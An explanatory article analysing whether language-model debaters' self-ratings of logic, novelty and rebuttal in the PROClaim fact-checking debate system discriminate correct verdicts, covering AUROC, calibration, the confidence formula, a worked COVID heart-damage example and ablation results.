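# Self-reflection scores in language-model debate: do ratings of logic, novelty and rebuttal track correct answers?

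## What is a self-reflection score, and what would it mean for it to track correctness?

A self-reflection score is a number that a language model gives its own arguments in a debate. In some systems, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and each grades its own case against fixed criteria after every round. PROClaim, the fact-checking system that Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) present in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching*, uses three criteria: logic, novelty and rebuttal. The ratings influence what evidence the system looks for next, when the debate stops and how confident the verdict is. Letting them influence confidence makes sense only if high ratings tend to go with right answers. Testing this takes care because several different numbers are called confidence or quality, and a number can be good in one sense but useless in another.

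### Agents, debates and judges

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model with a goal and some means of acting on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools, and calls the tools and their connecting code "scaffolding". Debating agents are fairly simple by comparison. Each receives a prompt containing its role, the evidence and the recent arguments, and returns a few paragraphs. Agents in PROClaim can also request a search of medical abstracts. One model may fill several roles. In PROClaim, DeepSeek-R1 is both the Critic, which rates the two debaters during the debate, and one of the three judges.

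Debates run in rounds, and some systems assign each model a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned models to propose or oppose a policy motion. Each model wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a rebuttal that had to quote the opponent's exact claim, then a closing speech that weighed the two cases. PROClaim also assigns sides, with one debater arguing for a factual claim and one against it. Other systems let each model choose its own answer. In Lin and Hooi's (2025) *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, two models answer a question independently, read each other's reasons, and may change their answers over two further rounds. An assigned side doesn't show what the model would have answered on its own, and assigning one can lower accuracy. Lin and Hooi also tested a system in which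 one model had to oppose the other's answer. It was less accurate than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons, and they observed the opposing model giving wrong answers to questions it could originally answer correctly.

The judge is the model or person that reads the debate and gives the verdict. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. PROClaim's three judges score evidence strength, argument validity and scientific reliability from 0 to 10, then vote on the claim. For evidence, 0–3 means weak, irrelevant or unreliable, and 7–10 means strong and credible. A rubric can also be used to grade the debaters without deciding the question. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had a separate model rate each debater's reasoning from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justification and use of evidence, and set the total to zero if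 the rater flagged a critical failure such as invented evidence.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

In PROClaim's self-audit, a debater rates its own argument on the flow and structural integrity of the reasoning, on whether it introduced new information or repeated old points, and on how effectively it addressed the opponent's latest points. The self-audit prompt has no item on whether the claim is true.

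Stated confidence is a prediction about an outcome. In one version of Lin and Hooi's system, each model gives a number from 0 to 100 for how likely its answer is to be correct. Prasad and Nguyen collected a private 0–100 bet on winning the debate, which differs from being correct because a debater can expect to win with a false claim. In both cases, the outcome can later show that the number was too high or too low.

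The third number is another model's rating of the argument. PROClaim's Critic scores both sides on logic, evidence coverage and rebuttal. Unlike the debaters' self-ratings, these scores come from a model that is grading other models' work and does not argue for either side. The Critic doesn't rate novelty, so its scores can be compared with the self-ratings only on logic and rebuttal.

Chowdhury and colleagues print a sample debate in which the debater defending a false claim gave itself a higher total score than its opponent gave itself. The claim was that damage to heart muscle cells does not accompany COVID-19 in hospitalised patients. After the first round, the debater defending it rated itself 0.78 for logic, 0.45 for novelty and 0.62 for rebuttal, while its opponent gave itself 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. With logic weighted slightly more than the other two, the totals were 0.633 against 0.550,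 and after the second round 0.730 against 0.550. The judges nevertheless rejected the claim by two votes to one. One debate can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can rate its case as coherent and responsive, perhaps even accurately, while arguing for something false.

Much of the research uses another quantity, the probability that the model assigns to the words it produces. Researchers read this probability directly from the model without prompting it for a self-assessment, and the probability can behave quite differently from the model's self-assessments.

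### Where self-critique came from

Researchers had language models write criticism of their own work before anyone used such criticism to weight a verdict. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The comments were supposed to be specific, for instance that code was slow because it used a loop where a formula would do. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs improved by about 20 percentage points on average.

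Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's score staying the same. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, because the reasoning looked consistent even when it contained an error. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gains rose above 5 points. So the models could often fix an answer once told it was wrong, but were weak at detecting the error themselves. Self-Refine used numerical scores in places, but only to decide when to stop or which draft to keep.

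*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, separated scoring from reflection. One component attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short account of what went wrong, which stays in memory for the next try. The score often came from outside the model. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator checked the model's answer against the recorded one. The written reflection added 8 percentage points over keeping only the previous attempt in memory, but the evaluator had already marked that attempt as failed. Chowdhury and colleagues cite both papers as precedents for their self-critique step. A PROClaim debater, however, rates itself without any such check, and its ratings then affect the confidence of the verdict. Neither 2023 system used self-critique for that purpose.

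### Discrimination and calibration

To say that a score tracks correctness can mean two things. The first is discrimination: right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for a tie:

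AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means that the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published AUROCs for models' confidence on factual questions and found that they clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%.

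The meaning of an AUROC depends on which two groups the score is meant to separate. Keramati and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.804 for one debater and 0.634 for the other, using the probabilities of the words in their arguments. These figures measure how well the probabilities identify reasoning that another model flagged as critically flawed, not how well they identify wrong answers.

The second meaning is calibration, which applies to probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

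ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of answers in all. Zero is perfect.

An invented example shows that a score can do perfectly on either ECE or AUROC and badly on the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and reports 0.8 every time. All its answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help anyone find the 20 mistakes. If the model instead reports 0.3 for each right answer and 0.2 for each wrong one, the AUROC becomes 1. The ECE rises to 0.60, because 80 answers have scores 0.7 below their accuracy and 20 have scores 0.2 above theirs.

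Real signals show milder versions of this. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of confidence signal had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. Yet one of them, based on the consensus of the model's behaviour, had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its high-scored and low-scored answers. (The three signals covered somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough.)

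The signal a study collects can matter as much as the measure it reports. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several signals on the same conversations. Before the user replied, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, close to guessing, while the probability of the answer's words had an AUROC near 0.85. After the user tried to persuade the model, the AUROC rose to 0.729 for stated confidence and fell to 0.630 for word probability. A finding about one signal therefore may not hold for another, including self-ratings of logic, novelty and rebuttal.

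### A rating is not a probability

A logic rating lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability, so its calibration is undefined. The rubric doesn't imply that 78% of arguments rated 0.78 will support the correct answer, so that rating can't be called overconfident or underconfident.

A researcher can calibrate self-reflection scores by using past debates with known answers to map ratings to probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe two common methods for model outputs in general. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of right answers among earlier cases in the same bin. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, σ(a·s + b), where s is the raw score and a and b are estimated from the data. A low expected calibration error (ECE) after either step partly reflects the fitting. If the ratings carry no information, a good fit will map all of them to roughly the overall success rate.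 The error can then be low even though the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the model that always reports 0.8.

Measuring discrimination requires only the ratings and a record of which answers were correct, with no mapping from ratings to probabilities. The scale can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. Applying the same increasing Platt curve to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order. Discrimination is therefore the first property to test for rubric ratings.

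### Comparing two debaters on the same question

Pooling scores across questions can make them seem to track correctness better than they do. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In the paper's measurements on five models, word-level certainty was also better at identifying questions a model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to one question. For one model, the within-question result was near chance.

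Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found this problem when they used confidence to weight votes among a model's answers. Asking the model to reply 0 or 1 on whether its answer was right gave the best calibration of four methods, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 after rescaling. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, this method favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time. Using the probability that the model attached to replying "1" gave a worse ECE, 0.030, but favoured the right answer 62.3% of the time.

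When two debaters are assigned opposite sides of a claim that is either true or false, exactly one is on the right side, whatever the models know, so it is hard to avoid comparing their ratings on the same question. A topic with plenty of published evidence may raise both debaters' ratings, and a topic with little may lower both, without favouring either side. The debaters' stated chances of winning should add up to about 100%, so Prasad and Nguyen could diagnose overconfidence from an average opening bet of 72.9% without knowing who deserved to win. Self-ratings have no such constraint. Both debaters can deserve a 0.9 for coherence, so any information about who is right has to lie in the difference between their ratings.

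The natural measure of whether a score tracks correctness is the correct side's win rate. Among disputes where one debater has the right answer and the other a wrong one, this is the share in which the debater with the right answer has the higher score. Lin and Hooi compute it, leaving out ties, for debates where each model gives its own answer. Their score was a rescaled word probability, not a self-rating. In the opening round on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correct model had the higher score in 263 of 394 disputes, or 66.8%. If ties count as half a win, the win rate equals the within-question AUROC averaged over the disputes.

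Even then, the scores can mislead if one model rates itself more generously than the other. In PROClaim's main debates, GPT-5-mini always argues for the claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 always argues against it. If one of them were generous enough to itself to score higher in every debate, the correct side's win rate would equal the share of claims on which that model happened to have the correct side. Swapping the sides and rerunning the debate would expose this, as would adjusting each model's ratings against its own past record.

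The same-question comparison is suited to choosing between two debaters. In PROClaim, the judges make that choice, and the winner's self-reflection score then raises or lowers confidence in their verdict. Testing this use of the score also requires a comparison across claims, to see whether verdicts are right more often when the winning debater rated itself highly.

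## How does a debater's rating of itself enter the verdict?

PROClaim's three judges decide a claim by majority vote. The debaters' self-audits don't count as votes, but they can still affect the outcome. They help steer the search for evidence and end the debate, and the judges see the self-audit ratings before voting. The ratings also change the confidence after the vote through simple arithmetic, so the size of that effect can be calculated.

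### Roles and rounds

Chowdhury and colleagues modelled the system on a courtroom. GPT-5-mini argues for the claim as counsel for the plaintiff, and DeepSeek-V3.2 argues against it as counsel for the defence. A third model, Qwen3-235B, acts as "the Court". It edits search queries, decides whether the debaters may call expert witnesses and can close the debate, but it doesn't give a verdict in that role. Hermes-3, a model with 405 billion parameters, plays the expert witnesses.

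The judges are Hermes-3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Each also has another role in the process, and DeepSeek-R1's is the Critic. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the debating models off the panel so that the models that build the arguments don't also judge them.

Before the debate starts, DeepSeek-R1 breaks the claim into the premises that would have to hold for it to be true. The system then searches a store of COVID-19 abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. A model scores each abstract from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system multiplies the two scores. It admits abstracts with a product above 0.5 and marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed. For example, an abstract that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for credibility has a product of 0.45, so the system would mark it as disputed.

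Each round begins with further searches. Each debater names a gap in the evidence, and each search can add up to three abstracts. The debater for the claim then writes two or three paragraphs with citations, and the debater against it responds. Either may ask the Court for an expert witness. After the arguments, each debater audits itself and the Critic scores both. The system then decides whether to hold another round, up to a limit of ten.

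When the debate ends, the two models swap sides and argue the claim again. Another model compares what each debater argued in its two roles and gives a consistency score out of 10. The judges read the records of both debates and choose one of three verdicts: supported, not supported or inconclusive. An inconclusive result counts as support, by analogy with a trial where the prosecution fails to prove its case. The debater for the claim can therefore win without convincing the judges, and its self-rating would then presumably be the one used to adjust the confidence.

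### The self-audit

The self-audit prompt contains the claim, the debater's last two arguments and the opponent's last two. The debater rates itself on logic (flow and structure), novelty (new information) and rebuttal (answers to the opponent's latest points). It also lists its flaws, writes one sentence on the evidence it still needs and summarises an improved version of its position.

The prompt doesn't include the evidence, so a debater can see that it cited an abstract but can't reread the abstract while rating itself. A coherent argument built on a misreading could still earn a high logic rating. The prompt includes only the debater's two most recent arguments. From the third round on, a point that the debater made in the first round, dropped in the second and then brought back could look new.

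The debaters are also told only the endpoints of their scale, 0 and 1, while the judges' rubric explains what low, middling and high scores for evidence mean. One model's 0.7 might therefore be another's 0.5. The order of the reply may matter too, because the debater gives its scores before listing its flaws. Language models write in sequence, so unless the model reasons privately before replying, it chooses its scores before it has put any flaw into words.

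A script then combines the three ratings into the self-reflection score, s:

s = 0.4 · logic + 0.3 · novelty + 0.3 · rebuttal

An argument with perfect logic that adds nothing new and rebuts nothing scores 0.4. The debaters don't see the weights or the rules that use the score, because Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to prevent them from manipulating the length of the debate. Hiding the rules probably stops a debater from aiming at a particular threshold, but it doesn't stop a model from habitually rating itself generously.

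### What the self-audit does during the debate

The next search for evidence depends on the debater's words, not its scores. The debater proposes a gap to fill, and the system appends the sentence about missing evidence from the debater's last self-audit. A language model turns this request and the last four messages of the debate into a short query, which the Court then edits. Two debaters that wrote the same sentences would make the same request, even if one gave itself 0.3 for novelty and the other 0.9. The request is partisan because the debater has to name evidence that would strengthen its case or challenge the opposition.

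The system has a separate test of novelty for the abstracts that come back. A small model converts each abstract into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two abstracts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The novelty of a new abstract d is

η(d) = 1 − (highest similarity between d and any abstract already in the pool)

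and the system rejects the abstract if η is below 0.2. If the closest abstract in the pool has a similarity of 0.85, for example, the new one has a novelty of 0.15 and doesn't get in. This calculation owes nothing to the debater's opinion. But it applies to documents, whereas the novelty rating applies to arguments, and the two can easily come apart. A debater can retrieve three new abstracts and ignore them, or draw a new point from an old one. A high value on either measure also leaves open which side the new material supports.

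The scores themselves come into play when the system decides whether to continue. It stops the debate if the self-reflection total, S, changes by less than 0.05 from one round to the next:

|S_t − S_(t−1)| < 0.05

The idea is that once the debaters no longer see their cases changing, further rounds will mostly repeat old arguments. The level of the scores doesn't matter, so two debaters who both stay at 0.3 will stop as readily as two who both stay at 0.9. For this purpose the ratings need to track whether the debate is still producing new arguments, not whether the answers are correct. Chowdhury and colleagues credit them with saving computation more than improving accuracy. A debate can also end because the Court closes it, the Critic declares it resolved, the searches stop finding new material or the tenth round is over.

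The third use is harder to trace. The judges' prompt includes the history of both debaters' self-ratings, along with the arguments, the evidence, the role-switch record, search statistics and the Critic's evaluations. It then sets out six stages of evaluation, but none includes instructions for using the self-ratings. A judge might ignore them, or it might take a debater's rising scores as a sign that its case was getting stronger. If so, the debater would influence the vote without formally having one. The self-ratings would then affect the verdict twice, because the winner's score also adjusts the confidence after the vote.

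The Critic's evaluations reach the judges by the same route, but they cover the use of evidence instead of novelty. The Critic defines logic in nearly the same terms as the self-audit but defines rebuttal differently. Its rebuttal score depends on whether a side addressed the opponent's strongest points, while the debaters rate how well they addressed the latest ones. A debater that replied to a weak recent objection and avoided a strong earlier one could honestly give itself a high rebuttal rating and deserve a low one from the Critic.

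The only assessments of the arguments in the confidence formula are the judges' scores and the winning debater's rating of itself. The formula omits the Critic's scores, which seems odd because the system already collects them and the Critic has no side to defend.

### What the score does after the vote

The confidence starts from two components, the share of judges in the majority and the scores that the judges gave. The system then adds an adjustment for role-switch consistency and another for self-reflection:

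confidence = 0.8 · (share of judges in the majority) + 0.3 · (judges' scores, rescaled to 0–1) + role-switch adjustment + self-reflection adjustment

If the result is above 1, the system cuts it to 1. The role-switch adjustment is +0.10 for a consistency score of at least 7, nothing for a score from 5 up to 7, and −0.05 for anything lower. The self-reflection adjustment depends on the winning side's s:

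self-reflection adjustment = (s − 0.5) × 0.6, but never less than −0.15

The confidence doesn't change if the winner's self-score s is 0.5. It rises by 0.30 if s is 1 and falls by 0.15 if s is 0.25 or lower. Raising the logic rating by 0.1 adds 0.024 to the confidence, and raising the novelty or rebuttal rating by 0.1 adds 0.018, as long as s is above 0.25 and the confidence is below 1.

A high self-rating can therefore raise the confidence twice as far as a low one can lower it. The adjustment changes only the confidence, so one debater's doubts couldn't overturn the panel's majority even without the floor, which Chowdhury and colleagues justify as a safeguard against that. The floor does introduce a small upward bias. If winners' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average adjustment would be about +0.02 instead of zero. Models that usually rate themselves above 0.5 would create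 a larger bias, since every such score raises the confidence whether or not the verdict is right.

The self-rating has the most influence when the judges disagree, which they did in 51.1% of cases. If the judges' scores average 7 out of 10 and the role-switch was consistent, a unanimous vote gives a confidence of 0.80 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 1.11 before self-reflection. A high self-rating then has no effect, because the confidence is already above the maximum, and the worst self-rating lowers it only to 0.96. With a 2–1 vote, the confidence before self-reflection is about 0.84, and the winner's self-rating can move it anywhere from 0.69 to 1.

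A split panel can still produce high confidence because the other components can make up for lower consensus. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the formula as a safeguard that prevents this, since a 2–1 vote reduces the consensus component from 0.80 to about 0.53. But in the 2–1 example above, a winner that rates itself 0.77 brings the confidence to 1, and their own sample debate, which also ended in a 2–1 vote, received a confidence of 0.902.

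### The heart-damage claim

The claim in that sample debate was that heart muscle damage is not associated with COVID-19 in hospitalised patients, and the recorded answer is REFUTE. The claim comes from *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), which built a test set from news articles that cite scientific papers. Annotators read a news paragraph and the abstract of a paper it cited, then chose or wrote a claim that could be checked against the abstract. They also wrote its negation and labelled each version as supported or refuted by the abstract. The heart-damage claim reads like one of these negations, although Wang and colleagues asked annotators to avoid words like "not" where possible.

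The ground truth therefore rests on a single abstract, while PROClaim's debaters argue from dozens of others. The debater on the wrong side of the label doesn't appear to have the better evidence here, though in principle that could happen. *Myocardial injury in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Changal, Veria and colleagues, 2021) pooled American studies covering 12,577 patients in 55 hospitals. It identified heart muscle injury mainly from troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. On average, 27.2% of patients had such an injury (9.2% to 51% across studies), and those patients were more likely to die.

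GPT-5-mini, defending the claim, argued, without denying that troponin levels rise, that raised levels are a general sign of severe illness and that patients without COVID-19 in the same hospitals had heart injury at similar rates. This is a reasonable argument that the damage isn't specific to COVID-19, but it doesn't show that the damage is absent or rare among COVID-19 patients. The debater hadn't invented the comparison, since the premises DeepSeek-R1 had drawn from the claim already included one about patients without COVID-19. The logic rating covers only flow and structure, and an argument like this can be orderly and well supported while missing the point on which the label depends.

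DeepSeek-V3.2, arguing against the claim, relied on autopsies that had found dead heart muscle cells and on the link between troponin and worse outcomes. The table below shows how the two debaters rated themselves. The last column gives the adjustment each would have received if it had won with that score.

| Round and side | Logic | Novelty | Rebuttal | Total | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
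| 1, for the false claim | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.633 | +0.080 |
| 1, against it | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.550 | +0.030 |
| 2, for the false claim | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.730 | +0.138 |
| 2, against it | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.550 | +0.030 |

Each debater's total is the weighted sum of its ratings. In the second round, the debater for the claim gets 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.34 + 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.73. Its opponent gets 0.28 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.55, the same as in the first round, because its novelty rating fell by 0.20, its rebuttal rating rose by 0.20, and the two have equal weights.

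The pattern may partly reflect how strictly each model rates itself. In the abridged arguments that Chowdhury and colleagues print, both debaters mostly repeated themselves in the second round. DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered its novelty rating from 0.50 to 0.30. GPT-5-mini raised its own from 0.45 to 0.60, although its main addition was a reply about the autopsy studies. One debate can't establish how the two models usually rate themselves, but its numbers illustrate how the formulas work.

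Chowdhury and colleagues report that S changed by 1.183 after the first round and 0.097 after the second. These figures are consistent only if S is the sum of both debaters' totals, starting from zero. The first-round sum is 0.633 + 0.550 = 1.183, the second-round sum is 0.730 + 0.550 = 1.280, and the difference is 0.097. Since this was above the stopping rule's threshold of 0.05, the debate continued. All of the second-round increase came from the debater defending the false claim, so its higher rating of its own case kept the debate open. The Court closed the debate in the third round.

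Because the two debaters' totals are added together, a rise of 0.10 in one and a fall of 0.10 in the other cancel out, and the debate stops even though the balance between them has shifted. The first round also counts as a change from zero. Chowdhury and colleagues report an average change of 0.38 per round across their debates and take this as evidence that the debaters keep developing new arguments. If that average includes first-round jumps such as the 1.183 here, much of it may reflect only that the scores began at zero.

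After the third round the models swapped sides. GPT-5-mini now argued that the evidence "definitively refuted" the claim it had just defended, and cited autopsy studies as proof. The consistency score was 8.5 out of 10, enough for the full bonus of 0.10, on the grounds that each model had stressed different parts of the evidence without contradicting itself. According to the case study, this score came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was one of the debaters and so was grading its own performance. In the general description of the system, however, DeepSeek-R1 does this scoring.

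The judges then rejected the claim, with Hermes-3 casting the dissenting vote. It had earlier testified as an expert witness that heart damage is associated with COVID-19 in hospitalised patients.

The published numbers nearly suffice to rebuild the confidence of 0.902. Two things are missing, the judges' scores for scientific reliability and the debaters' self-ratings from the third round. The judges gave 7, 7 and 8 for evidence strength and 8, 6 and 7 for argument validity, an average of 7.17. Suppose that the judges' component is a plain average of all their scores, that the missing reliability scores had the same average, and that the winner's self-rating stayed at its second-round level:

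| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges agree | 0.8 × 0.667 | 0.533 |
| Judges' scores | 0.3 × 0.717 | 0.215 |
| Role-switch consistency of 8.5 | fixed bonus | 0.100 |
| Winner's self-reflection score of 0.550 | 0.6 × 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 0.878 |

This is 0.024 below the reported figure. Either missing number could explain the gap. The winner might have raised its self-reflection score to about 0.59 in the third round, or the reliability scores might have averaged about 9.5. Both could also have contributed. If the judges' component is a plain average, the winner's self-rating must have raised the confidence whatever the reliability scores were, because the other components come to only 0.877 even with perfect tens for reliability.

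If one more judge had sided with the false claim, the same arithmetic would have given a confidence of 0.986 in the wrong verdict, compared with 0.878 for the right one. With the judges' scores and second-round self-ratings unchanged, GPT-5-mini's self-rating of 0.730 would have added 0.138 instead of 0.030.

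## Did the ratings track correctness in the system that introduced them?

Chowdhury and colleagues don't report how the logic, novelty and rebuttal ratings relate to correct verdicts. They give no correlation, no AUROC and no count of how often the debater on the right side rated itself higher, either for the separate ratings or for the weighted total. Their claims concern self-reflection as a whole. They say that it shortens debates with almost no loss of accuracy, that unstable self-ratings are a sign of a wrong verdict, and that the system's final confidence, which includes the winner's self-rating, is well calibrated. Self-reflection does shorten debates, though by less than they state. The evidence for the other two claims is weak.

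### 120 claims, three runs

Check-COVID, the set that Wang and colleagues built, has 1,504 claims. Chowdhury and colleagues used 120 from its test portion, all labelled as either supported or refuted, and ran the whole system on them three times. It was right on 95.0% of claims in the first run (114 of 120), 81.7% in the second (98) and 79.0% in the third. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs for each claim gave 81.7% again, which is the headline result. (The paper also lists a "weighted total" of 84.1%, but the three runs average about 85.2%.)

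Runs of the same system differed by as much as 16 points, a large spread against which the effect of any one component has to be judged. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the spread to chance effects that build up over a debate. In the third run, they say, the way the system split claims into premises biased its searches, and it missed more of the false claims. The first run got 114 claims right and the majority vote got 98, so the vote was wrong on at least 16 claims that the first run got right.

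The judges don't seem to have been much better in the first run. Their average agreement with the recorded answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.423 in the first run, 0.372 in the second and 0.384 in the third. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the rule that counts an inconclusive verdict as support. An inconclusive vote on a true claim lowers a judge's kappa, but the system's answer is still correct if the panel's verdict is inconclusive.

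PROClaim was right on 98 of the 120 claims. GPT-5-mini, which serves as the plaintiff, one of PROClaim's two debaters, was right on 103 (85.8%) when it answered alone in a single call with retrieved abstracts. It used 19.3 abstracts per claim on average, against 67.5 for the full system. DeepSeek-V3.2 alone reached 80.0%, and a plain debate with two debaters and one judge reached 71.7%. The five-claim difference between PROClaim and GPT-5-mini isn't decisive, since a 95% interval around 98 correct runs from roughly 74% to 88%, but there is no sign here that the courtroom format makes verdicts more accurate than GPT-5-mini's alone.

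Chowdhury and colleagues reply that a single call leaves no record of the opposing case to inspect, which is fair. They also point to a ceiling of 95.8%, the share of claims that at least one of the three runs got right. Reaching it would require knowing which run was right on each claim, and it is only one more claim than the first run got right. They don't give a best-of-three figure for GPT-5-mini.

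In single runs, the system was also right on 72.0% of 100 claims from HealthVer, another set of health claims, and 78.3% of 60 claims from FEVEROUS, which uses Wikipedia. The test without self-reflection was not repeated on either set.

### One claim out of 120

The most direct evidence on self-reflection is an ablation, a rerun of the system without it. The round counts in the table below combine the main debate and the one with sides swapped.

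| Version | Claims right | Accuracy | Rounds | Abstracts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98 | 81.7% | 5.47 | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| No self-reflection | 97 | 80.8% | 7.06 | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| One judge | 94 | 78.3% | 5.29 | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| No role-switching | 93 | 77.5% | 2.88 | 54.0 | 147,300 |
| No searches during the debate | 89 | 74.2% | 6.00 | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Plain debate | 86 | 71.7% | 2.00 | 12.1 | 18,900 |

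Removing self-reflection lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or one claim, which is far too small a difference to separate from chance. If 16 verdicts differed between two versions by chance alone, each equally likely to favor either version, the net difference would have a standard deviation of 4 claims, or 3.3 points, and gaps of up to about 8 claims would be unremarkable. So the result is compatible with self-reflection having no effect on accuracy, but also with a benefit or a harm of several points. Chowdhury and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each reduced version. If they ran each one once, they were comparing single runs with a majority vote of three runs, and the accuracy of single runs of the full system ranged from 79.0% to 95.0%.

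The ablation also removes several things at once: the steering of searches, the stopping rule based on the ratings, the confidence adjustment and presumably the history of self-ratings in the judges' prompt. The debates then ran longer and gathered 14 more abstracts per claim, and this extra evidence may have made up for any benefit lost by not steering the searches.

The confidence adjustment can't change a verdict, so it could not have affected the results of this test. Finding out whether it helps would require comparing the quality of the confidence figures with and without it, a comparison Chowdhury and colleagues don't report.

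The version without searches during the debate had the largest loss, nine claims, but it does not isolate the effect of steering the search because it also had adaptive stopping switched off and a limit of three rounds. Two debates that each run to that limit take exactly six rounds, which matches the 6.00 reported for this version. Chowdhury and colleagues instead read that figure as a sign that debates last longer when the evidence is weak.

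### Self-reflection as a cost saver

Chowdhury and colleagues call self-reflection an "economic governor". In their results, rounds per claim fell from 7.06 to 5.47 with self-reflection, and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) fell from 247,300 to 210,900.

The reported reductions of 29% in rounds and 17% in tokens are too high, however. Rounds fell by 1.59 from 7.06, which is 22.5%, and tokens fell by 36,400 from 247,300, which is 14.7%. The published percentages divide each fall by the smaller number in the pair, which gives the increase from removing self-reflection rather than the saving from using it.

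Self-reflection's saving of nearly 15% in tokens is still worthwhile, and would come to about 364 million tokens over 10,000 claims. But PROClaim still uses far more tokens than a plain debate, about 11 times as many with self-reflection and about 13 times as many without it.

The token saving is little evidence that the ratings are any good. Debaters that gave themselves the same scores every time, whatever they had written, would end the debate within two or three rounds and save even more. Stopping at better moments than a simple rule does would count in the ratings' favour. The two debates on a claim averaged about 2.7 rounds each with self-reflection and 3.5 without, so a fixed limit of three rounds might save most of the same tokens, with no extra computation. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test a fixed limit with the rest of the system intact, so we can't tell from their results whether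 the ratings work better than one.

### Unstable ratings as a warning sign

Chowdhury and colleagues also claim that wrong verdicts come from debates in which the self-ratings swing up and down. They follow the weighted total of the three ratings from round to round and say that its movement is more informative than the final confidence. They call this a "logic-level lie detector". If they are right, the ratings could be useful even if a high rating did not indicate a correct answer.

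The evidence is a figure with three panels, one each for debates that ended because the ratings settled, because the Court closed them and because the Critic declared them resolved. Each panel shows about ten debates, described in the caption as representative, with different colours for right and wrong verdicts. The figure therefore covers about 30 of the 360 debates. If the chosen debates had the usual share of errors, each panel would contain only about two wrong verdicts. Chowdhury and colleagues don't define instability as a number, give its average for right and wrong verdicts, test the difference or compare instability with the final confidence.

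Even if the pattern is real, it may be weak evidence about the ratings, because debate length alone could produce it. Difficult claims may lead to longer debates, which give the scores more chances to change, and judges are also more likely to get those claims wrong. The stopping rule ended 179 of the 360 debates because their ratings had settled, so those ratings were bound to look stable at the end. Showing the panels separately partly addresses these problems, but debates within a panel still differ in length. A proper test would compare right and wrong verdicts among debates with the same number of rounds, measuring how much each debater's total changed after the first round.

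PROClaim's confidence formula uses only the winner's last self-rating, so it ignores any signal in how the ratings change during the debate. A winner whose total went from 0.4 to 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.8 gets the same bonus as one that stayed at 0.8 throughout.

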